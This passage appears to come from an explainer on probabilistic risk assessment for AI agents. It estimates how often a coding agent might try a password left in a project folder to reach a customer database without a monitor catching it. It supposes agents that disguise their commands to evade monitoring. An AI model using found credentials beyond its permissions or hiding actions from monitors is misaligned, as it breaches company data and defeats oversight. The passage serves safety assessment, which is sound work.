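| The agent tries the password, per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The password works | 1 in 10 | Always |
| The monitor misses the attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three happen | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If the agent carries out a million tasks a year, the company could expect between one such breach in ten years and a hundred a year. That range is too wide to show compliance with an aviation limit, but the estimate is still useful because the company can see from the table where a simple change would have the most effect. If the company ensures that no password in a project folder opens the customer database, the second step almost never happens, and the uncertainty about the agent's behaviour matters much less.

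For this calculation, the assessor must make each estimate assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. A monitor that misses one attempt in a hundred overall might miss far more from an agent that has learned to disguise its commands, so the assessor needs the miss rate for that kind of agent. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend breaking complicated scenarios into steps and documenting the uncertainty in each, which makes such assumptions easier for a reviewer to challenge.

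An assessor using this method would examine agentic coding as one aspect among many, alongside knowledge of network security and access to the internet, whether or not the developer had trained for them. This avoids the mistake of assessing only what the developer trained for. But people drew up the taxonomy of aspects in advance, so it may also be incomplete, and the probability bands for events that have never happened are expert judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety completely, and they advise assessors to allow an ample margin for risks that nobody has foreseen.
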